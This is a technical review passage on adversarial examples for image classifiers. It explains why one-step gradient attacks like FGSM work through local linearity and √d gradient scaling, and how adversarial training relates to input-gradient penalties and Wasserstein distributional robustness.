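Goodfellow and colleagues start with a linear score $w\cdot x$. Let $m$ be the average absolute value of the $d$ weights. An adversary who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction changes the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1 = \epsilon md$ (they write $n$ for the number of inputs, so their version is $\epsilon mn$). If $m$ stays the same, this change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.007$, $m=0.01$ and the 150,528 pixel values of a 224 by 224 colour picture, each pixel value contributes 0.00007 on average and the total is about 10.5.

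The argument carries over to deep networks only if they are close to linear. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that engineers deliberately build them that way. ReLUs and maxout units are piecewise linear because this makes networks easier to train. Sigmoid units flatten out for large inputs, but people tune sigmoid networks to keep the units mostly in the middle range, where they are nearly linear. If the loss is roughly linear around $x$, the sign of the input gradient gives roughly the worst perturbation. For logistic regression, this result is exact.

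### How well the attack works

FGSM was very effective against the networks of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Data | $\epsilon$ | Error under attack | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
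| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, found similar results with other architectures. At $\epsilon=0.25$ on MNIST, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 0% for a sigmoid network, from 98.1% to 0.41% for a ReLU network, and from 99.35% to 5.62% for a convolutional network.

The radial basis function (RBF) network in the table does not extrapolate the way a linear model does, because each RBF unit responds only to inputs near a fixed point. The attack still caused many errors, but the network's average confidence fell from 60.6% on clean digits to 1.2% on the adversarial examples it misclassified. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a maxout network and the RBF network on random Gaussian images. The maxout network put more than half the probability on some digit 98.35% of the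 time, while the RBF network never did. The linear explanation predicts overconfidence on unusual inputs, because a linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the data.

Goodfellow et al. also tried to explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. They hypothesized that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data. To test this, they perturbed digits to attack a deep maxout network, then gave them to a shallow softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both misclassified a digit, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. This agreement is decent evidence for a shared linear component, though some of it probably comes from the digits themselves, since a damaged 4 looks more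 like a 9 than like a 0.

Averaging over models gave little protection either. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted a single member. If adversarial examples came from the quirks of individual networks, the ensemble's error should have been much lower when the attack targeted only one member.

### What a successful step shows

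A successful FGSM attack shows only that at least one perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's prediction, not that the loss rose linearly or by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$.

A nonlinear loss can make the attack work better than the formula predicts. In the earlier example, where the loss steepens from slope 1 to slope 10 at a kink, FGSM would succeed because of the nonlinearity. The attack's success also can't confirm the size of the gradient, because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's components. Goodfellow and colleagues say that a perturbation only has to have a positive inner product with the gradient and be large enough. They found that rotating the input by a small angle towards the gradient also reliably produced adversarial examples.

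The budgets in the table are also large. A change of 0.25 to each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit has an L2 norm of 7, while the digits typically have a norm of about 9. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this budget by arguing that the pixels are nearly binary and people can still read the perturbed digits. That makes the attack a reasonable test of the classifier, but the success of such a large step is weak evidence about how the loss behaves close to the image.

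We can conclude even less from a failed one-step attack. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses the error of the first-order expansion as a warning sign. If a defence increases this error, the loss has become more irregular around the data, which may stop one-step attacks without making the model more robust.

Nayebi and Ganguli based a defence on the linear explanation, training networks whose units stay in the flat, saturated part of their range. Accuracy under FGSM rose to between 94% and 98% without any training on adversarial examples. But saturated units have slopes close to zero, so an attack that relies on those slopes may be moving in a useless direction. Nayebi and Ganguli report that the networks also resisted iterative attacks, including second-order ones, but those rely on derivatives too. The results therefore don't show whether the networks lack nearby adversarial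 examples or whether these attacks failed to find them.

### Why the damage grows as √d

The $\epsilon mn$ argument assumes that the average size of a weight stays the same as the number of inputs grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that it shrinks in real networks, because standard initialisation draws a unit's weights with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs. This keeps signals from growing or fading as they pass through the layers.

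Take a single unit with $d$ inputs, scaled so that their mean square is 1, and give it Gaussian weights with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. The variance of its score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^d \frac{x_i^2}{d} = 1,$$

whatever $d$ is. The mean absolute weight is $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sqrt d$, or about $0.8/\sqrt d$. An adversary with an L-infinity budget therefore changes the score by about

$$\epsilon\cdot d\cdot\frac{0.8}{\sqrt d} = 0.8\,\epsilon\sqrt d.$$

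The change in the score still grows with dimension, but as $\sqrt d$ instead of $d$. With $\epsilon=0.01$, it is 0.44 for a CIFAR-10 image and 3.1 for a 224 by 224 colour image. The clean score has a standard deviation of 1, so the attack can reverse its sign for about a third of random weight draws with the CIFAR-10 image and nearly all of them with the larger one. The same growth holds for other Lp norms once the budgets are matched.

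It isn't obvious that this should survive in a deep network, where each input reaches the output along a huge number of paths. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that it does for ReLU networks built from fully connected and convolutional layers, with a cross-entropy loss at the end. They assume that:

- each unit after the input has a ReLU that blocks its signal half of the time, independently of the weights;
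- the units form layers, and no path crosses the same layer twice;
- the weights have mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to their unit;
- weights in different layers are independent, and different weights into the same unit are uncorrelated;
- every input coordinate has the same pattern of connections to the output.

Under these assumptions, the derivative of each output score with respect to each input coordinate is of order $1/\sqrt d$. The L2 norm of each score's gradient therefore doesn't depend on $d$, but its L1 norm grows as $\sqrt d$. The first-order damage from an L-infinity attack grows at the same rate. This scaling doesn't depend on the network's depth, width or arrangement of layers.

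The proof works by counting paths. With one hidden layer of $h$ units, each input coordinate is connected to the output by $h$ paths. The derivative of the output with respect to that coordinate is the sum of the weight products along the paths that no ReLU blocks. Each product has an average square proportional to $1/(dh)$, because its two weights contribute factors of $1/d$ and $1/h$. Products for different paths are uncorrelated, so their average squares add, and the average squared derivative is proportional to $h\times 1/(dh) = 1/d$. Adding another layer multiplies the number of paths by that layer's width and divides the average square of each product by the same width, so the result is still $1/d$.

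The most restrictive assumption is the one about the weights, because training changes them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge this and present their results as orders of magnitude that hold very well at initialisation, relying on experiments to check them for trained networks. The theorem doesn't cover residual networks, whose shortcut connections don't have random weights.

Average pooling, which replaces a block of units with their mean, is an exception that helps the defender. Its weights are $1/a$ for a block of $a$ units, smaller than the $1/\sqrt a$ of random initialisation, so each pooling layer should shrink the gradient by a factor of $\sqrt a$. In tests on CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling were more robust than those with strided convolutions or max pooling. The gain was smaller than predicted because after training their gradients were about ten times larger than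 at initialisation.

### Larger copies of the same images

To see whether trained networks follow the $\sqrt d$ rule, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per edge to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, which multiplies $d$ by up to 64 without adding information. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters and nearly the same structure at each size, using PGD training of various strengths. They then attacked the networks with PGD at a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range.

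As the images grew, the average L1 norm of the input gradient increased in proportion to $\sqrt d$, and the networks became more vulnerable. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size. Stronger PGD training reduced the growth and eventually removed it, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall. The reverse experiment, which shrank real 256 by 256 photographs, gave essentially the same dependence on size.

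The vulnerability didn't come from the data. A network could average the copies of each pixel and then process the result as it would the original image, which would leave the L1 norm of the gradient unchanged. Ordinary training did not find weights that do this, but strong PGD training behaved as if it had found them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that during training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. They suggest that away from the training data, networks tend to keep the gradients they had at initialisation.

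### Random networks

The $\sqrt d$ theorem gives the gradient at $x$ but does not bound the remainder, so it cannot guarantee that a step of finite size raises the loss by the predicted amount. Theorists have since proved such a guarantee for networks with random weights.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied random networks with one hidden layer and inputs of L2 length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. With high probability, the output and the L2 norm of its gradient are both of order 1. For smooth activations, the second derivative in any direction is at most of order $1/\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than $\sqrt d$. A step of constant length along the gradient, about $1/\sqrt d$ of the input's length,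 is enough to reverse the sign of the output. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, $1/\sqrt d$ is 1.8%.

Their proof also covers ReLU networks, despite the kinks throughout these networks. A small step switches only a few units on or off, and each unit contributes only a little to the gradient. For example, take 3,072 inputs, 10,000 hidden ReLUs and a step of length 1 at right angles to the input, chosen before the weights are drawn. Each ReLU switches with a probability of about 0.0057, so the step crosses about 57 kinks. Together, these crossings change the gradient by only about 11% of its length. The first-order expansion can therefore stay accurate even when the step passes through dozens of linear pieces.

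For ReLU networks of this kind, a single perturbation can work for many inputs. A ReLU's output is half its input plus half the input's absolute value, so the network is the sum of a linear function and a remainder that is the same for $x$ and $-x$. Bubeck and colleagues note that a step along the linear part's weights, which don't depend on $x$, could replace the gradient step. In their experiments, a gradient step reversed the sign of every output tested once $d$ and $k$ were above 50. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers, though these needed higher-dimensional inputs and wider layers.

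*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a one-step attack also works on random fully connected networks with several layers. The paper contrasts this result with a more general geometric argument that, in many high-dimensional distributions, most inputs must lie close to the boundary between two classes if each class takes up a fixed share of the inputs. That argument explains why adversarial examples are common but not why one gradient is enough to find them.

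Image classifiers are mostly convolutional. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that with probability at least 0.95, one gradient step of constant length reverses the output of a random convolutional network. For typical inputs, the step is again about $1/\sqrt d$ of the input's length. This is essentially the smallest possible, since even a single random linear unit needs a step that long.

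The idea of the proof is simple. Suppose the output is at most $a$ in absolute value, the gradient at $x$ has length at least $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance $2a/C$ of $x$. The gradient then has length at least $2C/3$ throughout that ball. Following it for a distance of $2a/C$ changes the output by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3},$$

which is more than $a$, so the sign reverses. (This version follows the gradient continuously, and the full proof handles a single straight step.) The hard part is to show that the gradient changes so little. Daniely and Mehalel do this by bounding how much a random convolution can stretch its input. They need smooth activations, which excludes the ReLU itself, a fixed number of layers, and layers that don't widen too much from one to the next. They conjecture that the result holds for ReLUs too.

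These theorems are good support for the linear explanation in the setting they cover, and they show that near-linearity can come from having many random weights, without anyone designing for it. But they cover random networks, and training can enlarge the margin and change the gradient's size and how fast it varies, so we need separate evidence for trained networks.

### Is linearity enough to cause adversarial examples?

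Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, accept that linear models can have adversarial examples but deny that linearity and high dimension explain them. They object that the $\epsilon mn$ argument is only about the change in the score. If the weights and pixels keep the same distributions, the clean score $w\cdot x$ also grows in proportion to the dimension, so the ratio of the change to the clean score stays constant.

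They tested this by training linear SVMs to tell 3s from 7s at two image sizes, 28 by 28 and 200 by 200, with the larger images made by interpolation. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 at both sizes, so 51 times as many pixels made the classifier no easier to fool.

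This is consistent with the $\sqrt d$ result because the two describe different weights. If the weights are unrelated to the input, the terms of $w\cdot x$ mostly cancel, so the clean score grows only as $m\sqrt d$ and the ratio of damage to score grows as $\sqrt d$. The ratio is constant if training has aligned the weights with the difference between the classes, because most terms then have the same sign and the clean score grows as $md$. A regularised SVM learns aligned weights because, for a given total weight on the copies of a pixel, spreading it evenly minimises the L2 norm. The convolutional networks trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images evidently kept a large random component in their weights.

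Tanay and Griffin also construct a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change the classification, an adversary has to turn the right half grey by shifting each of its 5,000 pixels by 0.5, and a person would then be unsure of the class too. No small attack exists, even though the formula is exact for this score and $d$ is 10,000.

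Their own explanation is that the boundary between the classes is tilted. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If a classifier puts a large weight on a direction in which the data barely vary, its accuracy hardly changes, but the boundary moves very close to the data. Suppose the first input is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, and the second input is always 0. The weights $(1,0)$ and $(1,10)$ classify the data equally well, with a margin of 1. To reach the boundary, the adversary needs an L2 perturbation of length 1 with the first set of weights, but only $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1, with the second.

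This can happen even when the data aren't perfectly flat. In one of Tanay and Griffin's examples, the variance in one direction is a million times smaller than in the other. Tilting the boundary along the flat direction from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the classifications. They measure the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the two class averages. They report that strong regularisation keeps this angle small in SVMs, while weak regularisation lets it grow.

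I think the two accounts explain different things. For a linear model the damage is $\epsilon\|w\|_*$ whatever the cause, and tilting is one reason why $\|w\|_*$ may be large compared with the margin. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient for adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin are right that it isn't, but they don't show that the first-order formula fails.

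Tilting is less well established for deep networks. *The Dimpled Manifold Model* notes that Tanay and Griffin's mathematics covers only the linear case. Tanay and Griffin do point out that the perturbations that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are visible and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those that fool the deep network GoogLeNet are invisible and look like noise. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes a network's tilt along low-variance directions, which would explain why the perturbations that fool adversarially trained networks look more like real image features.

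### How linear are trained networks?

People use "linear" for at least three claims about the region around an image: that the network is exactly linear there, that its gradient is nearly constant there, or that the gradient at the image points in a direction that raises the loss. FGSM needs only the third to be true, while the formula needs the gradient of the loss to be nearly constant.

Networks are not exactly linear over FGSM steps large enough to change their answer. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that finds every kink of a ReLU network along a straight line. They found that lines from test images to FGSM perturbations that changed the label crossed many linear pieces. In one set of tests on ordinarily trained networks, these lines usually crossed somewhat more pieces per unit of distance than lines in random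 directions. The median ratio was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76.

The number of kinks alone is a poor measure of the size of the remainder, as the random ReLU network with 57 kinks shows. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognise that the argument requires less than exact linearity, so they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients on each piece along the way. The average difference, weighted by the length of the pieces, was more than 250%. This is strong evidence that the gradient is not nearly constant over steps that change the label.

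A relative difference of 250% in the gradient is weaker evidence against FGSM. The gradient could have turned in another direction, or it could have kept its direction and become 3.5 times as large, in which case the attack does more damage than predicted. If the gradient measured is that of the loss, it can also change a lot even when the score is linear. A logistic classifier's score is exactly linear, but its loss gradient becomes about 11,000 times larger when the margin falls from 10 to 0.

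The evidence for the first-order account is better at smaller budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 networks with different methods and attacked them with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range. A network's average gradient norm almost determined the share of images whose label the attack changed, regardless of training method. Relative to the spread of pixel values, this budget is about one-eighth of the one Goodfellow and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The evidence is still indirect, because vulnerability could depend closely on gradient norm even if the loss did not rise by exactly $\epsilon\|g\|_1$.

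Other tests suggest that the gradient is much more constant in some networks than in others. *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training* (2020) compared measured robustness with the value predicted by local linearity and found them very similar for only a minority of datasets and training methods. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) measured the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. In a network trained on FGSM examples, with the architecture and data unchanged, this cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, and accuracy under PGD collapsed at the same time.

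Robustly trained networks tend to be more linear than ordinary ones, which fits poorly with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear". Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces per unit of distance in robustly trained networks. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measured the largest remainder within the budget and found that the loss became more linear as training used more PGD steps. This is consistent with the formula, in which the robust loss is high if either the gradient or the remainder is large. A network with a small, steady gradient avoids both. Vulnerability to small perturbations depends on the size of the gradient compared with the margin, and linearity only determines how far from the image the gradient still predicts the loss accurately.

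At the large budgets of the original attacks, 0.25 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the evidence supports only the weakest claim, that the gradient's signs give a harmful direction. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a maxout network's scores for one digit as they varied $\epsilon$. The scores followed long straight segments, and the network gave the same wrong answers over a wide range of $\epsilon$. But this is only one example, and the loss can curve even where the scores are nearly linear. Even the direction can stop being useful. After the collapse in FGSM training, FGSM reached a much lower loss than PGD did within the same budget.

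## How do unified frameworks connect adversarial training and gradient penalties?

Adversarial training and gradient penalties are the same method to first order, even though one changes the training data and the other changes the loss. This is because the loss on an attacked input is roughly the clean loss plus $\epsilon\|g\|_*$. Several groups have built frameworks on this approximation. The frameworks differ mainly in which norm they use, how they compute the penalty and how the adversary divides the budget among the examples.

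### Mixing clean and attacked inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on a weighted average of the loss on each clean input and the loss on its FGSM version:

$$\alpha L(x)+(1-\alpha)\,L\big(x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big).$$

They set $\alpha=0.5$ in every experiment. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, to first order, such an equal mix penalises the dual norm of the input gradient with weight $\epsilon/2$. Let $\delta$ be the perturbation that maximises the first-order expansion, so that $g\cdot\delta=\epsilon\|g\|_*$. Then

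$$\tfrac12L(x)+\tfrac12L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;\tfrac12L(x)+\tfrac12\big[L(x)+\epsilon\|g\|_*\big]=L(x)+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\|g\|_*.$$

For other values of $\alpha$, the weight is $(1-\alpha)\epsilon$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues identify the L2 version with double backpropagation, a regulariser from 1991.

Training only on attacked inputs with half the budget gives the same first-order penalty as training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs with the full budget. These two objectives and the clean loss plus the penalty are still different functions. In the logistic example with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the equal mix gives a loss of 0.367, attacked inputs alone with a budget of 0.05 give 0.363, and the clean loss plus the penalty is 0.360.

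Goodfellow and colleagues used the equal mix to train a maxout network on MNIST with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The error on clean test digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used the error on attacked validation digits to decide when to stop training. The average error over five runs was 0.782%. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%.

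Adversarial training also cut the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, but a related result fits the first-order account badly. The adversarially trained network had a slightly higher error, 19.6%, on perturbations computed for the original network than on those computed with its own gradient. If its loss were linear over the whole budget, no perturbation within that budget could raise the loss more than its own FGSM step. The 17.9% therefore probably understates how vulnerable the network was. When it misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

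### DataGrad

A gradient penalty is awkward to minimise, because the weight update needs the derivative of a derivative. Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, show how to approximate it with ordinary backpropagation. Their framework, DataGrad, minimises

$$\lambda_0L_0+\sum_j\lambda_j\,R_j(\nabla_xL_j),$$

where the $L_j$ may be losses for different tasks and each $R_j$ is a penalty on an input gradient. The simplest case has one loss and one penalty, $L(x)+\lambda R(g)$.

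Let $v$ be the gradient of $R$ with respect to $g$. By the chain rule, the weight gradient of $R(g)$ is the rate at which the weight gradient of the loss changes as the input moves along $v$. DataGrad estimates this rate by taking a small step $\phi$:

$$\nabla_\theta R(g)\approx\frac{\nabla_\theta L(x+\phi v)-\nabla_\theta L(x)}{\phi}.$$

Multiplying by $\lambda$ and adding the gradient of the clean loss gives the weight update's direction:

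$$\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\phi}\Big)\nabla_\theta L(x)+\frac{\lambda}{\phi}\nabla_\theta L(x+\phi v).$$

If $R$ is the L1 norm, then $v$ is the sign of the gradient and $x+\phi v$ is an FGSM example with budget $\phi$. The update is then the same as for training on a mix of clean and attacked inputs, where the attacked inputs have weight $\lambda/\phi$. Setting $\lambda=\phi/2$ gives Goodfellow and colleagues' equal mix, which agrees with the $\epsilon/2$ result. Setting $\lambda=\phi$ removes the clean inputs, as in a 2015 method by Nøkland.

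The penalty view also allows weightings of clean and attacked inputs that would make little sense as data augmentation. In one DataGrad experiment, $\lambda$ was ten times $\phi$, so the main task's update added ten times the gradient on attacked inputs and subtracted nine times the gradient on clean ones. The network still classified 98.63% of clean test digits correctly.

All these methods hold the perturbation fixed during the weight update, even though it depends on the weights. This drops a term that is zero if the perturbation is the exact maximiser, contrary to Ororbia and colleagues' claim that it is generally nonzero when the budget limits the perturbation. For an L2 budget, the loss gradient at the best perturbation points straight out of the ball, while a small change in the weights can only slide the perturbation along the ball's surface. The two directions are perpendicular,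 so the dropped term is zero. For an L-infinity budget, the best perturbation is usually a corner of the box, and a small change in the weights does not move it.

Goodfellow and colleagues raised a related concern: because the derivative of the sign function is zero, the training gradient cannot account for how the adversary's perturbation changes with the weights. The same argument shows that, to first order, this change can be ignored. They also tried perturbations that they could differentiate through, such as small rotations towards the gradient, but these had a much weaker regularising effect.

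Ororbia and colleagues tested DataGrad on MNIST, using networks with three hidden layers of 784 ReLUs. They chose the settings of each method by accuracy on clean validation digits and then attacked each network with its own FGSM examples:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at $\epsilon=0.05$ | Accuracy at $\epsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 97.99% | 49.06% | 10.83% |
| L1 weight decay | 98.41% | 71.69% | 30.05% |
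| DataGrad, L1 penalty | 98.83% | 94.41% | 83.74% |

The DataGrad network had $\lambda=0.01$ and $\phi=0.1$, which amounts to a mix of 90% clean and 10% attacked inputs. Choosing the settings by clean accuracy understated how well weight decay can resist attacks. With L1 weight decay ten times stronger, accuracy reached 74.35% on FGSM examples computed for the unregularised network at $\epsilon=0.1$, but clean accuracy fell to 97.73%. DataGrad still did better on the same examples, with 94.27%. All of these attacks took a single step, so the results give little evidence about robustness to stronger attacks.

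DataGrad's L2 version barely helped. Single-task networks trained with it scored 12% to 20% on the same FGSM examples. This is weak evidence against L2 penalties, because Ororbia and colleagues define theirs as the *squared* L2 norm. Its gradient with respect to the input gradient $g$ is $2g$, so the perturbation shrinks with $g$ and is tiny for confident predictions. A true L2 attack rescales $g$ to use the whole budget. The same choice probably explains why their L2 attacks never lowered any network's accuracy below about 92%, which led them to conclude that such attacks matter much less than FGSM.

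### Which norm should the penalty use?

Lyu and colleagues had proposed a family of methods indexed by the norm of the budget:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta;\theta)\;\approx\;\min_\theta\;L(x)+\epsilon\|g\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

FGSM training is the case $p=\infty$. In practice, the method computes the best first-order perturbation and trains on the perturbed input, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. This "gradient regularisation" is therefore adversarial training with a one-step attack rather than direct minimisation of the penalty.

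They preferred $p=2$, which gives an L2 penalty that treats every direction of the gradient alike. They considered the L1 penalty from $p=\infty$ unnatural because it treats some directions differently from others, and they disliked the L-infinity penalty from $p=1$ because it acts only on the steepest coordinate. The L2 penalty is a reasonable default for a regulariser, but the L1 penalty is the match for an adversary with an L-infinity budget, since the box of allowed perturbations also treats directions differently.

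Lyu and colleagues also connect $p=2$ to random noise. They expand the loss to second order and approximate its matrix of second derivatives by $gg^\top$. The second-order term is then $\epsilon^2/2$ times the trace of that matrix, which is also what Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\epsilon$ in each coordinate adds to the average loss. The two terms are equal for a binary linear classifier, because its loss curves only in the direction of its gradient, but they generally differ when the loss also curves in other directions. Even when the terms are equal, the noise is much larger than the adversarial perturbation, with a typical L2 length of $\epsilon\sqrt d$ instead of $\epsilon$.

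Their main results are error rates on clean test images:

| Data and network | Dropout only | With $p=\infty$ | With $p=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, maxout | 0.94% | 0.84% | 0.78% |
| MNIST, convolutional maxout | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.39% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional maxout | 12.93% | not tested | 12.28% |

Both kinds of adversarial training improve on dropout alone, but the evidence for $p=2$ over $p=\infty$ is weak. The MNIST test set has 10,000 digits, so the two methods differ by six digits in one comparison and two in the other. According to a footnote in the paper, FGSM training later also reached 0.78%, with a different architecture and early stopping.

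The budgets in the comparison also differed greatly. The L2 budget was 1 for MNIST, while the fully connected network trained with FGSM had an L-infinity budget of 0.25. By Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' rule for matching budgets, an L2 budget of 1 corresponds to an L-infinity budget of about 0.036 on 784 pixels, a seventh of the 0.25 used with FGSM. Any difference in results could therefore come from the norm, the strength, or both. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that strength matters, since an L-infinity budget of 0.1 worked better than 0.25 for the convolutional network.

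They tested robustness by adding Gaussian noise to the images, not by running an attack. With noise of standard deviation 0.3, training with $p=2$ lowered the fully connected network's error on MNIST from 2.42% to 1.29% and the convolutional network's from 20.17% to 14.36%. On CIFAR-10 the error only fell from 16.88% to 16.80%. These results are little evidence of robustness to adversaries because, to first order, noise of this size changes the loss by a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.3\|g\|_2$, while the perturbations the MNIST networks had trained on raise it by $\|g\|_2$.

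### A direct comparison on CIFAR-10

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that Lyu and colleagues never compared the penalty with training on attacked inputs. They made that comparison in the CIFAR-10 experiment that linked vulnerability to gradient norm. They trained many copies of one network with six convolutional layers, using one of six methods for each copy and varying the strength:

- an L1 or an L2 penalty on the input gradient;
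- equal mixes of clean inputs and one-step L-infinity or L2 attacks;
- PGD training with seven steps per attack;
- a "cross-Lipschitz" penalty, which an earlier paper had derived from formal robustness guarantees.

They then attacked every network with PGD and recorded how many predictions changed.

At each strength, the penalty and the one-step attack with the matching norm gave nearly identical average gradient norms and vulnerability. The L1 and L2 curves also almost coincided once the strengths were rescaled by $d^{1/p}$. The curves of accuracy against vulnerability were nearly the same for gradient penalties, one-step attacks and PGD training. Only the cross-Lipschitz penalty did clearly worse, at high strengths.

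This is good evidence for the equivalence, because the $\epsilon/2$ result correctly predicted which penalty strength would match each attack size. The agreement with PGD is even more informative, because PGD could have exploited curvature that the penalty does not measure.

The close match between the L1 and L2 penalties surprised the researchers. They attribute it to the two norms of the gradient being almost exactly proportional across their networks, as one would expect if the gradient's entries behave like uncorrelated random numbers with the same variance. For normally distributed entries, the L1 norm of a CIFAR-10 gradient is about 44 times its L2 norm, so penalising one norm also penalises the other. This makes it more likely that the small advantage Lyu and colleagues found for $p=2$ came from the strength of the training or from chance. Networks whose gradients concentrate on a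 few pixels would not have this fixed ratio, so the choice of norm could matter for them.

The attack budget in this experiment was 0.5% of the pixel range, about one-sixth of 8/255, the usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10. A budget this small favours a first-order theory.

### Sharing the budget across examples

So far every example has had its own budget. A more general adversary can shift the whole data distribution, moving some examples far and others hardly at all. The usual limit is on the Wasserstein distance, which measures the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another by moving probability from place to place. If the adversary moves example $i$ by $\delta_i$, the limit of order $r$ is

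$$\Big(\frac1N\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^r\Big)^{1/r}\le\epsilon.$$

The first-order penalty follows from using Hölder's inequality a second time. Suppose the adversary moves example $i$ a distance $t_i$. The best direction raises its loss by $t_i\|g_i\|_*$ to first order, so what remains is to choose the distances. Hölder's inequality, applied to the examples instead of the coordinates, gives

$$\max_{t}\;\frac1N\sum_it_i\|g_i\|_*=\epsilon\Big(\frac1N\sum_i\|g_i\|_*^s\Big)^{1/s},\qquad\frac1r+\frac1s=1.$$

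The penalty is therefore a moment of the same dual norm. When $r=\infty$, no example may move farther than $\epsilon$, $s$ is 1, and the penalty is the average from the pointwise formula. When $r=2$, it is the root mean square. Suppose there are two examples whose gradients have dual norms of 1 and 7, and $\epsilon=0.1$:

| Order $r$ | Penalty | Distances moved | First-order rise in average loss |
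|---|---|---|---|
| $\infty$ | $\epsilon$ times the mean | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | $\epsilon$ times the root mean square | 0.02 and 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 1 | $\epsilon$ times the maximum | 0 and 0.2 | 0.7 |

The adversary in this derivation moves each example as a whole, but the Wasserstein limit also allows splitting an example's probability among several places. He and colleagues show that this extra freedom makes no difference to first order. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, prove the formula with explicit error bounds, which are of order $\epsilon^2$ when the gradient is Lipschitz and $r$ is at least 2. They also prove that for $r=\infty$ the distributional problem exactly equals the pointwise one at any budget.

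When $r=1$, by contrast, the adversary can gain by splitting the probability and moving a tiny fraction of it extremely far, to where the loss is steepest. For the logistic loss of a linear score, Gao and colleagues show that the worst-case average loss is exactly the clean loss plus $\epsilon\|w\|_*$, even if the loss is nearly flat at every training example. If the norm on inputs is L-infinity, this penalty is L1 weight decay with coefficient $\epsilon$. So adding the penalty that Goodfellow and colleagues called more "worst case" than adversarial training to the clean loss gives the exact robust loss for this more powerful adversary.

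Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, turned the formula for $r=2$ into an attack and ran it on published CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist pointwise attacks. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the networks' average accuracy was 57.66% under a standard suite of pointwise attacks and 45.46% under the distributional attack. The attack worked this well only with a loss that is flat for misclassified images. With a similar loss that keeps rising after an image is misclassified, accuracy was 79.00%, because the attack used budget to raise the loss on images that were already wrong, which caused no new errors.

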